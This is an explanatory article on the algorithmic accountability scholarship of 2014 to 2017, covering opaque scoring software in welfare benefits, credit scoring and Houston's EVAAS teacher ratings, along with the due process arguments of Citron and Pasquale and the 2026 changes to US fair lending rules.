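# Black-box algorithms and the algorithmic accountability scholarship of 2014 to 2017

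## What algorithmic accountability scholarship was

Algorithmic accountability is the aim of making the people who run automated decision systems explain, justify and correct what those systems do. The phrase also names a body of scholarship, centred on the United States, that lawyers, computer scientists, sociologists and journalists produced between 2014 and 2017. They wrote mainly about scoring systems, software that turns data about a person into a number or rank used to decide how to treat that person. Lenders, employers, schools and courts used such software by then, and the people it scored could rarely find out how it calculated their scores.

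### How a scoring system works

Suppose a lender wants to predict which applicants will default. (The lender is invented, but the steps are the usual ones.) It starts from past records, say 50,000 old loans, each marked repaid or defaulted. Its analysts choose features, meaning the facts about a borrower that the rule may use: here, payments missed in the past year (*m*) and years in the current job (*y*). A statistical program then fits a rule to the records by searching for the weights that best separate the bad loans from the good ones. With logistic regression, a very common method, the result might be

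*s* = −2 + 0.9*m* − 0.1*y*

and the formula 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)) turns *s* into an estimated probability of default. Last comes a cut-off. If the lender refuses everyone above 30 percent, an applicant with two missed payments and three years in the job (*s* = −0.5, about 38 percent) gets no loan. An applicant with the same job history and one missed payment (*s* = −1.4, about 20 percent) gets one.

Errors and biases can enter at each step. The records cover only people the lender lent to, so the rule is fitted without data on how applicants the lender rejected would have repaid. A feature that looks harmless, such as a postcode, can stand in for race. The cut-off determines how many good borrowers the lender will refuse to avoid one bad loan, which is a policy choice that data alone cannot settle.

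Much government software contains no fitted rule. The legal scholar Danielle Keats Citron sorted agencies' systems into three types in *Technological Due Process* (2008), a law review article that was the starting point for much of the later work. In rules-based systems, programmers translate a statute or regulation into decision tables, and a "rules engine" applies the tables to the facts of a case. Data-matching systems compare databases to judge whether two records belong to the same person. Data-mining systems, the type closest to the lender's fitted rule, search large databases for patterns and correlations.

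Whether someone wrote a rule by hand or a program learned it from data matters for accountability because it changes what counts as a mistake. The Food Stamp Act, which governed federal help with buying food, limited unemployed, childless adults to three months of benefits, with six exceptions that referred to further exceptions. A programmer who codes the three-month limit but leaves out the exceptions has made an error that anyone can demonstrate by comparing the code with the statute. No statute specifies the lender's weight of −0.1, so a critic can ask whether it predicts well or whether using it is fair, but not whether it copies the law correctly.

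### The black box and three kinds of opacity

A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people can observe but whose workings they cannot. In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016) pointed out that testers cannot generalize from the inputs they try to other inputs unless they know the program's internal structure. They gave the example of cars whose control software detected an emissions test and reconfigured the engine to pass it, so a tester who saw only the results would have passed them. They also described a credit application that includes the applicant's gender. Nobody can tell from the application and the decision alone whether gender affected the decision. Testers who try a broad range of inputs can still expose some kinds of discrimination, which is the idea behind the algorithm audit.

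Opacity is a broader concept than the black box. A decision is opaque when the people it affects cannot understand or check it, which can happen even if the system's workings are public. *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016), by Jenna Burrell, a sociologist at the University of California, Berkeley, distinguished opacity caused by deliberate secrecy, by technical illiteracy, and by the scale and complexity of machine learning itself. Later writers borrowed this division more often than any other.

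The "No Fly" list, which the US government uses to keep suspected terrorists off aircraft, is an example of deliberate secrecy. Officials would not tell travellers whether they were on it, arguing that people who knew could evade the system. They also withheld the matching algorithm. Companies, by contrast, keep secrets to protect their products from competitors.

The benefits software that Colorado adopted in 2004 is an example of opacity caused by technical illiteracy. A systems analyst told Citron that even if the state had published the code, deciphering it would have taken much time and money. A claimant who had lost her food stamps could have had the whole program and still not understood it.

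Burrell's examples of the third kind were a spam filter and a neural network that reads handwritten digits. The filter gives a weight to each word in a long vocabulary and adds the weights, so no single word explains why a message was sent to the junk folder. The network does not break its task into parts that a person would recognise, such as finding a horizontal bar or a closed loop. Even an expert with full access to the code and data has the same difficulty explaining the results as everyone else.

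Each kind of opacity needs a different remedy. Disclosure, or inspection by a trusted auditor, addresses secrecy, while education and expert help address illiteracy. None of these does much about complexity. The options there are simpler models, partial summaries of what a model does, or keeping machine learning out of some decisions. A single system can also be opaque in more than one way. By Citron's account, even the administrators of the No Fly system could not understand the logical and factual bases of its inferences, so a court that lifted the secrecy would not have made those inferences understandable.

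### Due process, and whom it binds

American law already had rules for people facing official decisions they could not check. Procedural due process is the constitutional guarantee of notice and a fair chance to respond before the government takes life, liberty or property. The Fifth Amendment imposes it on the federal government and the Fourteenth on the states. "Property" includes benefits that a statute entitles someone to receive. Courts have held, for instance, that an agency must offer a hearing with evidence and witnesses before it ends a person's Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes.

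Not every loss earns a hearing of that sort. The leading case on how much process the government owes is *Mathews v. Eldridge*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1976. A state agency had written to a man named Eldridge that it proposed to end his disability payments, and had given its reasons. He disputed one point about his medical condition in writing and said that the agency already had enough evidence. The agency ruled against him in May 1972, and the Social Security Administration told him that July that payments would stop and that he had six months to ask for reconsideration. He sued instead. The Court held that the Constitution did not require an evidentiary hearing before the payments stopped, and it set out three things for judges to weigh:

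1. the private interest at stake;
2. the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly deprive someone of that interest, and the probable value of additional safeguards;
3. the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

The test essentially weighs the benefit of an extra procedure against its cost. If *V* is what the claimant stands to lose, Δ the reduction in the chance of a wrong decision, and *C* the cost of the procedure, the test favours the procedure when Δ × *V* exceeds *C*. Judges do not put numbers to these terms, but the formula makes it easier to see where software causes trouble.

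Due process also restrains only governments, a limit that mattered greatly to the scholarship. The Supreme Court has said that the Fourteenth Amendment "erects no shield against merely private conduct, however discriminatory or wrongful", as quoted in Justia's *Equal Protection of The Laws*. The Constitution requires a state agency that cuts off benefits by computer to give its clients notice and a hearing, but it places no duties on a bank that refuses a loan by computer, though a statute may. Scholars who wanted to extend due process to private scoring therefore had to argue for new law or argue by analogy.

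### Citron's "Technological Due Process"

Citron wrote about the public side of that line. Her main example was the Colorado Benefits Management System, which from September 2004 helped to decide who received Medicaid, food stamps and other welfare in the state. Between then and April 2007, its programmers wrote more than nine hundred incorrect rules into it. One rule denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer on the basis of income and asset limits that no law authorised, and the state took about two years to correct it. Another cut off food stamps for people with past drug problems, against Colorado law. The system also gave food stamps to college students who did not work the hours that federal law required. The error rate in food stamp decisions rose from about 2.9 percent before the launch to 7.4 percent a year after it, compared with a national rate of 5.5 percent.

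The evidence for this is unusually good, since Citron used a public-records request to obtain the state's own notes on the rules it had fixed. She acknowledged that Colorado was a worst case, but argued that milder failures may be more dangerous, because a system that fails less spectacularly can keep its illegal rules for years without anyone looking.

Her legal argument starts from a division in American administrative law. Due process protects a person when an agency decides their individual case, while an agency making a general rule usually has to publish a draft and take public comments. A programmer who miscodes a regulation does both, creating an unpublished general rule and applying it to each claimant.

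Citron gave the example of a sixty-year-old woman who loses her apartment, spends two weeks at her sister's and then lives on the street. Federal law treats her as homeless, which can mean more food stamps, but the software does not. The caseworker may have misrecorded her stay with her sister, or a programmer may have wrongly excluded anyone who had stayed with relatives. The software also required caseworkers to enter whether she was a "beggar", a question with no basis in federal or state policy, and the answer may have counted against her. She is entitled to a fair hearing if the facts were wrong, and to a chance to comment on the rule if it was new, but she cannot find out which happened because the system, in Citron's phrase, "is a black box".

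Caseworkers in Colorado, California and Texas reviewed and finalised the computer's recommendations about claimants, but large numbers of wrong decisions still went through. Citron blamed automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer instead of looking for evidence. Her support for this was partly indirect, because it came from the states' error counts and research on how people in other settings treat automated advice, not from a study of the caseworkers themselves. She expected hearing officers to have the same bias.

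An expert who could examine the code might persuade a sceptical hearing officer, but the *Mathews* test works against a claimant who asks for one. In a hypothetical case, an expert costs $20,000, the benefits are worth $4,000, and the testimony lowers the chance of a wrong decision by 25 percentage points. The gain is $1,000, so a court refuses. But if the expert finds a faulty rule that would have affected a thousand later claimants in the same way, one repair protects all of them and the gain is nearer $1 million. Traditional hearings do not spread their cost in this way, because the state must pay for each one. Citron therefore wanted courts to weigh the fixed cost of examining software against the errors avoided across all future cases. The result depends on how likely the code is to be faulty. In Colorado the chance was high, but in a well-tested system most examinations would find nothing,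 and a claimant cannot know beforehand which kind of system she faces.

The other remedies in the article were more practical:

- Every system should keep an audit trail, a record of the facts and the actual rules behind each small decision, so that the agency can give real reasons. The Colorado and Texas systems had none, though their designers could have included them.
- Hearing officers should receive training about automation bias and should explain in detail any reliance on the computer's findings.
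- Vendors should publish their source code, with exceptions for cases such as the No Fly list.
- Agencies should run test cases written by independent policy experts before launch, during the rollout and after every change of policy.
- Agencies should not automate decisions that call for discretion, such as judging a plea of extenuating circumstances.

Most of these carry over to learned rules, but testing against known answers largely does not. A test case needs a correct answer to compare with the computer's. Regulations provide that answer for food stamps, but nobody can write down beforehand the correct probability that a particular borrower will default. The scholars who took up Citron's programme after 2014 faced more and more systems without such answers, and had to find other ways to show that a score was wrong or unfair.

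### Who took part, and where they met

Much of this work developed around a small number of meetings. New York University hosted a conference called "Governing Algorithms" in May 2013, according to The Kurzweil Library's *Algorithms and Accountability Conference* (2015), an announcement of the follow-up conference. Machine learning researchers got their own venue on 12 December 2014 with Moritz Hardt and Solon Barocas's *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, soon known as FAT/ML. It was a one-day workshop in Montreal at NIPS, one of the field's main conferences. Cathy O'Neil, a data scientist who attended, wrote in *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014), a post on her blog mathbabe, that when she left her job in 2011 to study these questions, nobody else was thinking about them as far as she knew.

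The organisers presented the workshop as a response to a White House review of big data earlier that year, which had warned of an "impenetrable set of algorithms" and of discrimination without discriminatory intent. NeurIPS's *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning* lists their technical questions. They asked how to remove discriminatory bias from a classifier while keeping it accurate, whether a classifier could be both expressive and easy to interpret, whether it would remain accurate once the public knew which signals it relied on, and whether there were practical ways to test an existing classifier for compliance with a policy.

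FAT/ML met again in Lille in July 2015 and in New York in November 2016. The work at Lille included a method for building fairness constraints into a classifier, according to MPI-SWS's *(F)airness, (A)ccountability, (T)ransparency and (E)xplainability in Data-driven Decision Systems*. The series led to a full conference, FAT\*, in New York in February 2018, with more than 450 people expected to attend. The conference continues as ACM FAccT.

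Law schools ran the other meetings. At NYU School of Law's *Algorithms and Accountability Conference*, on 28 February 2015, the opening speakers included Barocas and Frank Pasquale, a law professor whose book *The Black Box Society* came out that year. In its *Call for Abstracts*, Yale Law School's Information Society Project invited papers for "Unlocking the Black Box", an April 2016 conference on algorithmic accountability in the professions. There Kroll and colleagues, a Princeton group of computer scientists and lawyers that again included Barocas, proposed cryptographic methods that would let an agency prove it had followed its own rule without revealing everything about the rule. In April 2017 NYU held another conference, *Algorithms and Explanations*, on when decision-makers owe an explanation to the people they decide about. Microsoft helped pay for both NYU conferences.

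Journalists had a smaller part in the circuit, though their investigations supplied some of its best-known evidence. Nicholas Diakopoulos, who taught journalism at the University of Maryland, co-organised a workshop there in 2016, the Human-Computer Interaction Lab's *Algorithmic Accountability and Transparency*. Reporters and researchers discussed investigations of Uber's changing prices and of how search engines handled political information, and participants then developed their own story ideas.

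On 12 January 2017, the US Public Policy Council of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest scientific society in computing, issued its *Statement on Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability* (2017). The Council handles ACM's dealings with the US government on computing policy, but its statements do not necessarily represent ACM's views. The statement's seven principles were awareness of bias, access and redress, accountability, explanation, data provenance (a record of how builders collected the training data), auditability, and validation and testing. ACM's European policy committee joined the Council in reissuing the statement on 25 May, and ACM SIGAI's *Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability* (2017) announced the reissue to AI researchers.

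Several of the principles resemble the remedies Citron proposed nine years earlier, especially the demands for records and testing. The ACM US Public Policy Council was more cautious about openness. It did not ask for the general release of source code, and it accepted that privacy, trade secrets or the risk of people gaming a system could justify showing training data only to authorised reviewers. The principles were not binding, and Stuart Shapiro, the Council's chair, conceded in ACM's *Influential Computing Researchers and Practitioners Announce Steps to Prevent Algorithmic Bias* (2017) that following them could not guarantee unbiased algorithms. The Council was firmest that institutions should be held responsible for the decisions their algorithms make, even when nobody can explain in detail how the algorithms produce their results.

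## Credit scores and the secret rating of consumers

Citron used credit scoring to extend her ideas about due process from government agencies to private companies. In *The Scored Society*, Citron and Pasquale (2014) argued for safeguards on every kind of software that ranks people, using credit as their case study. American law already regulated credit scoring to some extent, so any safeguard they found missing there was likely to be missing elsewhere too.

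A credit score is a three-digit number that estimates how likely a person is to repay a debt. FICO, formerly Fair, Isaac & Co., sells the best-known one, which runs from 300 to 850. The data come from three credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, which collect records of people's debts and payments and have also developed their own scores. In 1995 Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, announced that a borrower needed a score of at least 660 for a loan to count as a prime investment. Borrowers with lower scores got "subprime" offers.

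Because FICO and the credit bureaus were private firms, Citron and Pasquale had to argue from due process by analogy. In their view, a scorer that decides who can buy a house has power much like a government's, so regulators should hold it to the values behind due process, such as accuracy and a chance for the person being scored to take part. The strength of the analogy depends on the evidence that scores treat people badly. Citron and Pasquale criticized scores as opaque, arbitrary, and disproportionately harmful to women and minorities.

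### The evidence for the three charges

Opacity was the easiest to establish. The bureaus routinely refused requests for details of their systems, which no outsider could audit. One commentator cited in the article reported that they had refused to give the formula even to the Federal Reserve Board. FICO did announce the relative weights of broad categories, but borrowers could not learn from these whether using 25 percent of a credit limit was better or worse than using 15 percent. In 2008 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, brought a case against the card company CompuCredit over an undisclosed scoring model. The FTC said the model penalised customers for using their cards to pay for things such as marriage counselling and tyre repairs. In Burrell's terms this is mostly opacity by secrecy, though a score that draws on hundreds of shifting variables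 would be hard to follow even if the formula were published.

Citron and Pasquale's main evidence for calling credit scores arbitrary was a study of 500,000 credit files, in which 29 percent of consumers had scores that differed by at least 50 points across the three bureaus. They reasoned that gaps that large meant a substantial proportion of the scores were arbitrary, unless the bureaus had different aims that they were not disclosing.

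In the summer of 2002, the Consumer Federation of America and a trade association, the National Credit Reporting Association, compared the three credit scores in each of 502,623 merged files. The scores ran from about 400 to 800. According to the federation's report, *Millions of Americans Jeopardized by Inaccurate Credit Scores* (2002), the median gap between a person's highest and lowest score was 35 points, and 4 percent of people had a gap of 100 points or more. The researchers then examined 51 files closely to find out why the scores differed. In 78 percent of them, a revolving account in good standing, such as a credit card, was missing from the records. In 43 percent, the records conflicted about how often the consumer had paid the same account 30 days late.

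So a good part of the gap came from the bureaus' files. According to a footnote in *The Scored Society*, about 70 percent of the dispersion remained after the three bureaus introduced a shared scoring formula, VantageScore, in 2006. Because a single formula gives identical data the same score, the remaining differences had to come from the files.

The study therefore supports a narrower criticism than the one the article drew from it. A borrower's score depended on which bureau the lender asked, which is arbitrary from the borrower's side. But the study is not evidence that the secret formulas were arbitrary, and US law already offered the remedy it suggests, correcting the files. The study was also twelve years old when the article appeared, and the trade association's director admitted that 51 files were too few to generalise from reliably.

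The errors could still be expensive for people near a cut-off. Mortgage lenders in 2002 wanted a score of 620 for a prime loan. On a 30-year mortgage of $150,000, a borrower wrongly put on the subprime rate of 9.84 percent instead of 6.56 percent would pay $124,067 more in interest. Researchers at the Consumer Federation of America read 1,704 files by hand and classed a fifth of them as at risk, because the scores were close to the cut-off and far enough apart to matter. The federation estimated that inaccuracy would harm at least a fifth of the at-risk consumers and benefit another fifth, or about 4 percent of all the files in each case.

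Nobody could give a reliable national figure. GAO's *Consumer Credit*, testimony from Congress's audit office, said that the lack of comprehensive information on the accuracy of credit reports "inhibits any meaningful discussion" of how to improve it. GAO explained that to measure the harm, a researcher would need to know people's scores and how a change in score altered the lender's decision. Opacity therefore also protected the industry from the second charge, because outsiders could not collect the evidence to prove or refute it.

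The article's other example of arbitrariness is much weaker because it rests on a single report from a blog. In 2010 a campaign urged homeowners to demand proof that the companies collecting their mortgage payments had a legal right to them, and one man's credit score allegedly fell 40 points after he did so. Citron and Pasquale called this the tip of an iceberg of complaints. Without the scoring formula, no one could check whether his request had caused the drop.

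Credit scoring can cause disparate impact, which is disproportionate harm to a legally protected group, whether or not anyone intends it. A formula may give low marks to migratory work or low-paid service jobs. If most of the people in those jobs belong to racial minorities, lenders using the formula will turn down minority applicants more often. Discrimination elsewhere in life can also make it harder for someone to pay bills, and the late payments then enter the credit file as neutral facts. And a low score raises the price of the next loan, which makes the predicted default more likely.

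Much of the article's evidence that this happens came from insurance, where companies also used credit data. A 2003 report to the Ohio Civil Rights Commission gave the opinion that the practice "very likely" had a disparate impact on poor and minority residents. The insurer Allstate paid a multi-million-dollar settlement over claims that its credit scoring had led to discrimination against about five million African-American and Hispanic customers, and it agreed to let the plaintiffs' experts criticise its future models. However, the settlement did not establish that Allstate had discriminated, and insurers' scores are different from lenders' scores. On lending, the article cited research and testimony that African Americans and Latinos tend to have lower scores.

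Lower average scores for one group are poor evidence of what causes the disparity, because even a perfectly accurate score would be lower on average for a group with lower incomes and less savings. One way to test for bias is to compare default rates among people from two groups who have the same score. If one group defaults less often, the score has been underrating its members. That comparison requires scores, repayment records and data on race together, which outsiders rarely had. Citron and Pasquale acknowledged that without the source code and the programmers' notes, they could not know for sure whether human bias had entered the scores.

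### Why the law opened the file and left the formula closed

Congress passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act in 1970 because it worried that companies could use growing databases in ways consumers could not see. The Act gave people the right to inspect their credit records, demand corrections and add a note about any unresolved dispute. In return, the credit reporting industry won immunity from defamation suits, with some exceptions. These consumer rights suit credit files because an entry such as "paid 60 days late in March" is a claim about the past, which the consumer can often refute with a bank statement.

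A credit score is inferred from a consumer's credit file, and the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 did not cover scores. In 2003 Congress required the bureaus to disclose scores to consumers, for a fee capped by the FTC, along with four "key factors" behind each score. The bureaus still did not have to disclose the formulas for calculating scores. These remained trade secrets, and courts kept them confidential even when FICO and the bureaus sued each other.

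The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination in lending. Regulation B, which implements it, bars scoring systems from using certain facts, including race, religion and the likelihood that someone will have children. It also requires a lender that refuses credit to give the principal reasons, which must accurately describe the factors it scored.

A notice from the invented lender in the previous section would tell the refused applicant that missed payments were the reason, but not how much each one counted, where the cut-off lay, or that one fewer would have got her the loan. Real explanations were often vaguer. In nearly 70 percent of the 1,704 reports that the Consumer Federation of America examined, the main factor given was "serious delinquency, derogatory public record, or collection filed" or some combination of these, with no indication of which account was responsible.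 Citron and Pasquale added that phrases such as "too many revolving accounts" were common even for people with high scores.

The article found that few people went to court to enforce their rights under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and attributed this to legal costs that usually exceeded the money at stake.

### Remedies at the four stages of scoring

Citron and Pasquale divided scoring into four stages: gathering data, calculating scores, disseminating them and using them. They proposed different rights at each stage. For the first, they wanted to extend the rights of the 1970 Act to any firm that had collected data on more than 2,000 people, whatever it did with the data. This would have covered data brokers, companies that compile and sell personal information. Some brokers refused to say where their data came from because they had signed confidentiality agreements with their sources.

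The law had left the calculation of scores secret. "The Scored Society" argued that the calculations should ideally be public. At a minimum, the FTC should have access to the data, the source code and the programmers' notes. Most systems would be audited biannually, and those of firms with a troubling record more often. The agency's technologists would run hypothetical consumers through the software and look for patterns tied to race, nationality, gender or sexual orientation. The FTC would then issue an assessment of the system's arbitrary results and its effects on protected groups.

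Test cases for credit scores would have no right answers, unlike Citron's test cases for welfare software. A tester can still discover that two applicants who differ only in their postcode get different scores. To judge whether the difference is justified, the FTC would need to know how real borrowers from those postcodes had repaid their loans.

A ban on sharing scores might have been unconstitutional, because in 2011 the Supreme Court had struck down a state's limits on the sale of prescription data as a restriction on speech. "The Scored Society" therefore proposed only that scorers notify people when they share a score or data with someone else, which would add speech without restricting any.

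"The Scored Society" (2014) proposed licences and audits for scores used in employment, insurance and health care. Private certifiers, licensed by federal agencies such as the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, would carry them out. A certifier could keep particularly sensitive data out of a score. At the time, data brokers were selling lists of rape victims, of AIDS patients and of parents whose child had died in a car crash.

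Other proposals were meant to help the people being scored. Audit trails would record the correlations and inferences behind each score, so that consumers could challenge a wrong one. If the scorer insisted on confidentiality, a court could place the technical details under a protective order, or neutral experts could examine the trail on the consumer's behalf.

The other proposal was interactive modelling, software that lets people see how a change in their history would alter their score. In the paper's example, a woman has a bill thirty days overdue. She can pay it now with a payday loan at a very high interest rate, or work overtime and pay it in forty days, when it will be seventy days late. If passing the sixty-day mark lowers her score by 100 points, the loan may be worth taking, but if it lowers it by only five, she should probably wait. Under the rules of 2014, she could not find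 out how many points she would lose.

Canada already had a similar tool for would-be immigrants, who could enter various scenarios and see how a graduate degree or better French would affect their points. The bureaus could object that they change their formulas often and cannot predict next month's score. The proposed solution was to use old versions of the software to show how a decision would have affected a person's score on, say, three past dates. This would help people plan, but only the audits at the calculation stage could address whether the formula was fair.

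Most of the programme needed legislation, which the authors did not expect Congress to pass soon. They thought the FTC could start with its existing power over "unfair" practices, meaning those that cause substantial harm which consumers cannot reasonably avoid and which outweighs the benefits.

### *The Black Box Society* and qualified transparency

Pasquale's book *The Black Box Society* (2015) discussed credit scoring as part of a broader study of three fields: reputation, where companies and data brokers profile people; search, where firms such as Google decide which pages and businesses the public will find; and finance, where banks use models to value securities and measure their risks. Pasquale objected that in all three, firms learn more and more about people, while people learn very little about the firms. The fields also overlap. For example, *The Scored Society* had described how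 investors before the 2008 crisis relied on credit scores as an assurance of quality when they bought bundles of mortgages.

The book separated three ways of keeping a system closed. Real secrecy is a physical or technical barrier, such as a locked door or a password. Legal secrecy is a duty of silence, such as one imposed by trade secret law or a confidentiality agreement. Obfuscation is deliberate concealment after secrecy has failed, as when a company answers a request for information with millions of pages. Real and legal secrecy together correspond roughly to Burrell's deliberate secrecy. Obfuscation resembles the complexity she described in machine learning, but it is created on purpose, so a regulator can forbid it or demand a simpler product. A rule against obfuscation would do little about a model that is hard to understand because of how it learned.

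Pasquale's main remedy was qualified transparency, which means disclosure to chosen reviewers instead of to everyone. He had used the term in the title of a 2010 article on internet companies, and the closed expert review in *The Scored Society* applies the idea. In his book, disclosure varies in how much a firm reveals, to how many people, and how soon. A credit bureau might, for example, show a regulator its full code today, give researchers an old version in five years, and tell the public only which kinds of data it uses.

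Disclosing a credit-scoring system only to a regulator greatly weakens the usual arguments for secrecy, because competitors cannot copy it and borrowers cannot exploit it. But the person scored still cannot check anything and has to trust the regulator.

### Gaming, stigma and dependence on experts

Credit bureaus usually argue that if they published their scoring formulas, people would game them by changing what the formulas measure without becoming more likely to repay. Citron and Pasquale conceded that if everyone knew four was the ideal number of credit accounts, the people most desperate for a loan might be the first to make sure they had four. But they found no adequate evidence that gaming was a serious problem in credit, where the signals are far harder to fake than the links website owners use to fool search engines. They also weighed the risk of gaming against the known harms of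 secrecy, which included making it harder for wronged consumers to argue their case and for outsiders to build better scores. The legal scholar John Danaher agreed with them in a 2014 post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, and added that successful gaming may mean the score was flawed to begin with.

The strength of the reply to the gaming objection depends on what the score measures. A borrower can game a rule about missed payments only by no longer missing them, which is what the lender wants. But the number of accounts is easy to change and has no direct connection with repaying. The newer scores that most worried scholars relied on similar incidental signals, such as where people shopped. Both the gaming objection and the case for inspection are strongest for those scores.

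Interactive modelling weakens the compromise further, because users can work out the formula if they try enough inputs. Suppose the invented lender's website displays the estimated chance of default for any history a visitor types in. With no missed payments and no years in the job, it shows 11.9 percent, which corresponds to *s* = −2. One missed payment raises this to 25.0 percent (*s* = −1.1), and one year in the job with no missed payments lowers it to 10.9 percent (*s* = −2.1). From these three results, the visitor can calculate all three numbers in the rule, which are −2, 0.9 and −0.1. A real score with hundreds of variables would take far more queries, and a bureau could round its results or limit the number of queries, but it could not offer every consumer an exact simulator and also keep its formula entirely secret.

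In *Transparent Predictions* (2013), Tal Zarsky, a law professor at the University of Haifa, considered separately what happens when an organisation reveals its data, its method of analysis and its use of the results. He argued that telling the public what kinds of data a system uses carries little risk, and Citron and Pasquale cited him in support. He thought publishing the patterns it finds was more dangerous, because the public may think badly of everyone who shares a suspect trait. If a lender announced that people who buy generic groceries default more often, landlords and employers might hold those purchases against them too.

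*The Scored Society* replied to such arguments for secrecy in general terms, saying that the threat pervasive secret scoring posed to human dignity outweighed them. It did not show that this threat was a greater harm than stigma. Closed review is a better reply, because an FTC technologist can examine a pattern without publishing it.

Zarsky also responded to the article in *Understanding Discrimination in the Scored Society* (2014). He argued that "discrimination" covers several different wrongs, which need different justifications and remedies. The criticism is fair, because the article moves quickly from biased programmers to biased data to correlations that happen to track race, and treats access to the code as the way to investigate them all. An inspector who reads the code might find a rule that somebody wrote to exclude a group. A low score for migratory work is harder to judge, because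 it may predict default accurately and still fall mainly on minorities. Inspection would reveal that conflict, but lawmakers would have to decide whether accuracy excuses the harm.

Danaher thought the proposals might be too idealistic, because people already overwhelmed with information may never use their new rights. He also worried that the reforms would empower the experts who can understand scoring systems more than the people scored. The rarity of credit discrimination suits supports his first point. He left the second unresolved in Philosophical Disquisitions, adding that powerful human elites may at least be a familiar danger. Qualified transparency makes this second problem worse because it limits who may inspect the systems. Interactive modelling is the only proposal in the article that a borrower could use without an expert, but it also leaks the most information about the scoring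 system.

### US credit rules in late 2026

The duty to explain a refusal has changed little since 2014. On 22 April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a rule that amends Regulation B in three ways. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), a law firm's guide, the rule removes disparate impact, narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying, and puts new limits on special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. It does not change the duty to give reasons, so a lender whose software refuses someone must still name the principal factors.

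The federal government has moved away from the testing that Citron and Pasquale wanted. A CFPB rule that took effect on 21 July 2026 takes the position that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not authorise disparate-impact claims. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), this is the first time in nearly fifty years that the agency responsible for the regulation has taken this position. The CFPB received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed. KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* (2026) summarises the agency's legal argument, which is that the Act's ban on discrimination "on the basis of" race and other traits does not refer to the effects of an action.

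The change matters especially for secret formulas. An examiner can find a disparate impact by comparing how often a lender approves different groups, which requires the lender's decisions but not its code. To prove deliberate discrimination, which remains illegal, an examiner needs evidence of how and why the lender built the formula, which a black box hides. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026) reported that the CFPB will no longer use the statistical method. Federal banking agencies have also loosened their guidance on how banks should manage model risk, adopting what Burlingham, in *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Scale Back ECOA Protections*, calls a "more flexible, principles-based approach".

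Lawyers disagree sharply about the rule. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) defends it as a disciplined return to the statute's text and considers it particularly important for lenders as algorithmic underwriting spreads. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026) argues that it ruins the agency's fair lending enforcement.

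The courts may yet reverse the CFPB's rollback of fair lending rules. Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations sued the agency in federal court in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026. The National Consumer Law Center is among their lawyers. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* counts this as the second challenge. The agency's survival has also been at issue in court. In September a federal judge ruled that the administration's 2025 attempt to halt the agency's funding was unlawful, the third such decision according to Berry (2026), in *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding*.

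The federal Act does not override stricter state laws. New Jersey has adopted a disparate-impact rule, and the Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike it down. Romero (2026) reported in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* that the lenders say the rule pushes them towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids.

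## Teacher ratings in Houston and the right to check a score

Houston's teachers worked for a public school district, which is part of the government. When the district began to push teachers out over a secret score, they could therefore invoke the Constitution directly, without the analogy with government that Citron and Pasquale had used against credit bureaus. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), Stephen Smith, a magistrate judge of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas, allowed their due process claim to go forward because no teacher could check whether her score was correct.

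The district introduced a new appraisal system in the 2011–12 school year that rated teachers on instructional practice, professional expectations and student performance. Student performance made up half of a teacher's appraisal from 2012 through 2014 and 30 percent in 2014–15. Where it had enough test data, the district measured student performance with the Educational Value-Added Assessment System (EVAAS), a statistical model licensed from the software company SAS.

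### How EVAAS rated a teacher

A value-added model tries to separate a teacher's effect on test results from everything else that affects them. Raw results would favour teachers whose students were already strong, so the model looks at growth. In outline, the rating took three steps:

1. SAS's software estimated how much the test scores of a teacher's students had grown, and compared this with the statewide average for the same grade or course. The difference was the teacher's EVAAS score.
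2. Dividing the EVAAS score by its standard error, a measure of how far chance is likely to have thrown the estimate off, gave the Teacher Gain Index.
3. The index placed the teacher in one of five bands.

| Teacher Gain Index | Rating |
|---|---|
| 2 or more | Well above |
| 1 to just under 2 | Above |
| −1 to just under 1 | No detectable difference |
| −2 to just under −1 | Below |
| Less than −2 | Well below |

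Suppose two teachers' estimates both have a standard error of 2 test points. The first teacher's students grew 4.02 points less than the state average, so her index is −4.02/2 = −2.01, and she is rated "well below". The second teacher's students grew 3.98 points less than the average, so her index is −1.99, and she is rated only "below". Their estimates differ by 0.04 points, although either could easily be wrong by 2 points. One of the teachers' experts wrote in the case that there was no meaningful difference between −2.01 and −1.99.

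Dividing by the standard error has a less obvious effect. For a simple average, the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of students. If individual students' growth has a standard deviation of 10 points, a teacher with 25 students has a standard error of 2 and a teacher with 100 has a standard error of 1. A shortfall of 2.5 points then gives the first teacher an index of −1.25 and the second −2.5, so they get different ratings for the same result. (SAS's own calculation was more elaborate, and secret.)

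Chance alone would also put some teachers in the bottom band. If the errors follow a normal curve, a teacher whose true effect is exactly average has about a 2.3 percent chance of an index below −2. Among 1,000 such teachers, about 23 would be rated "well below" in any year, even if no one made a mistake.

### From a rating to a lost job

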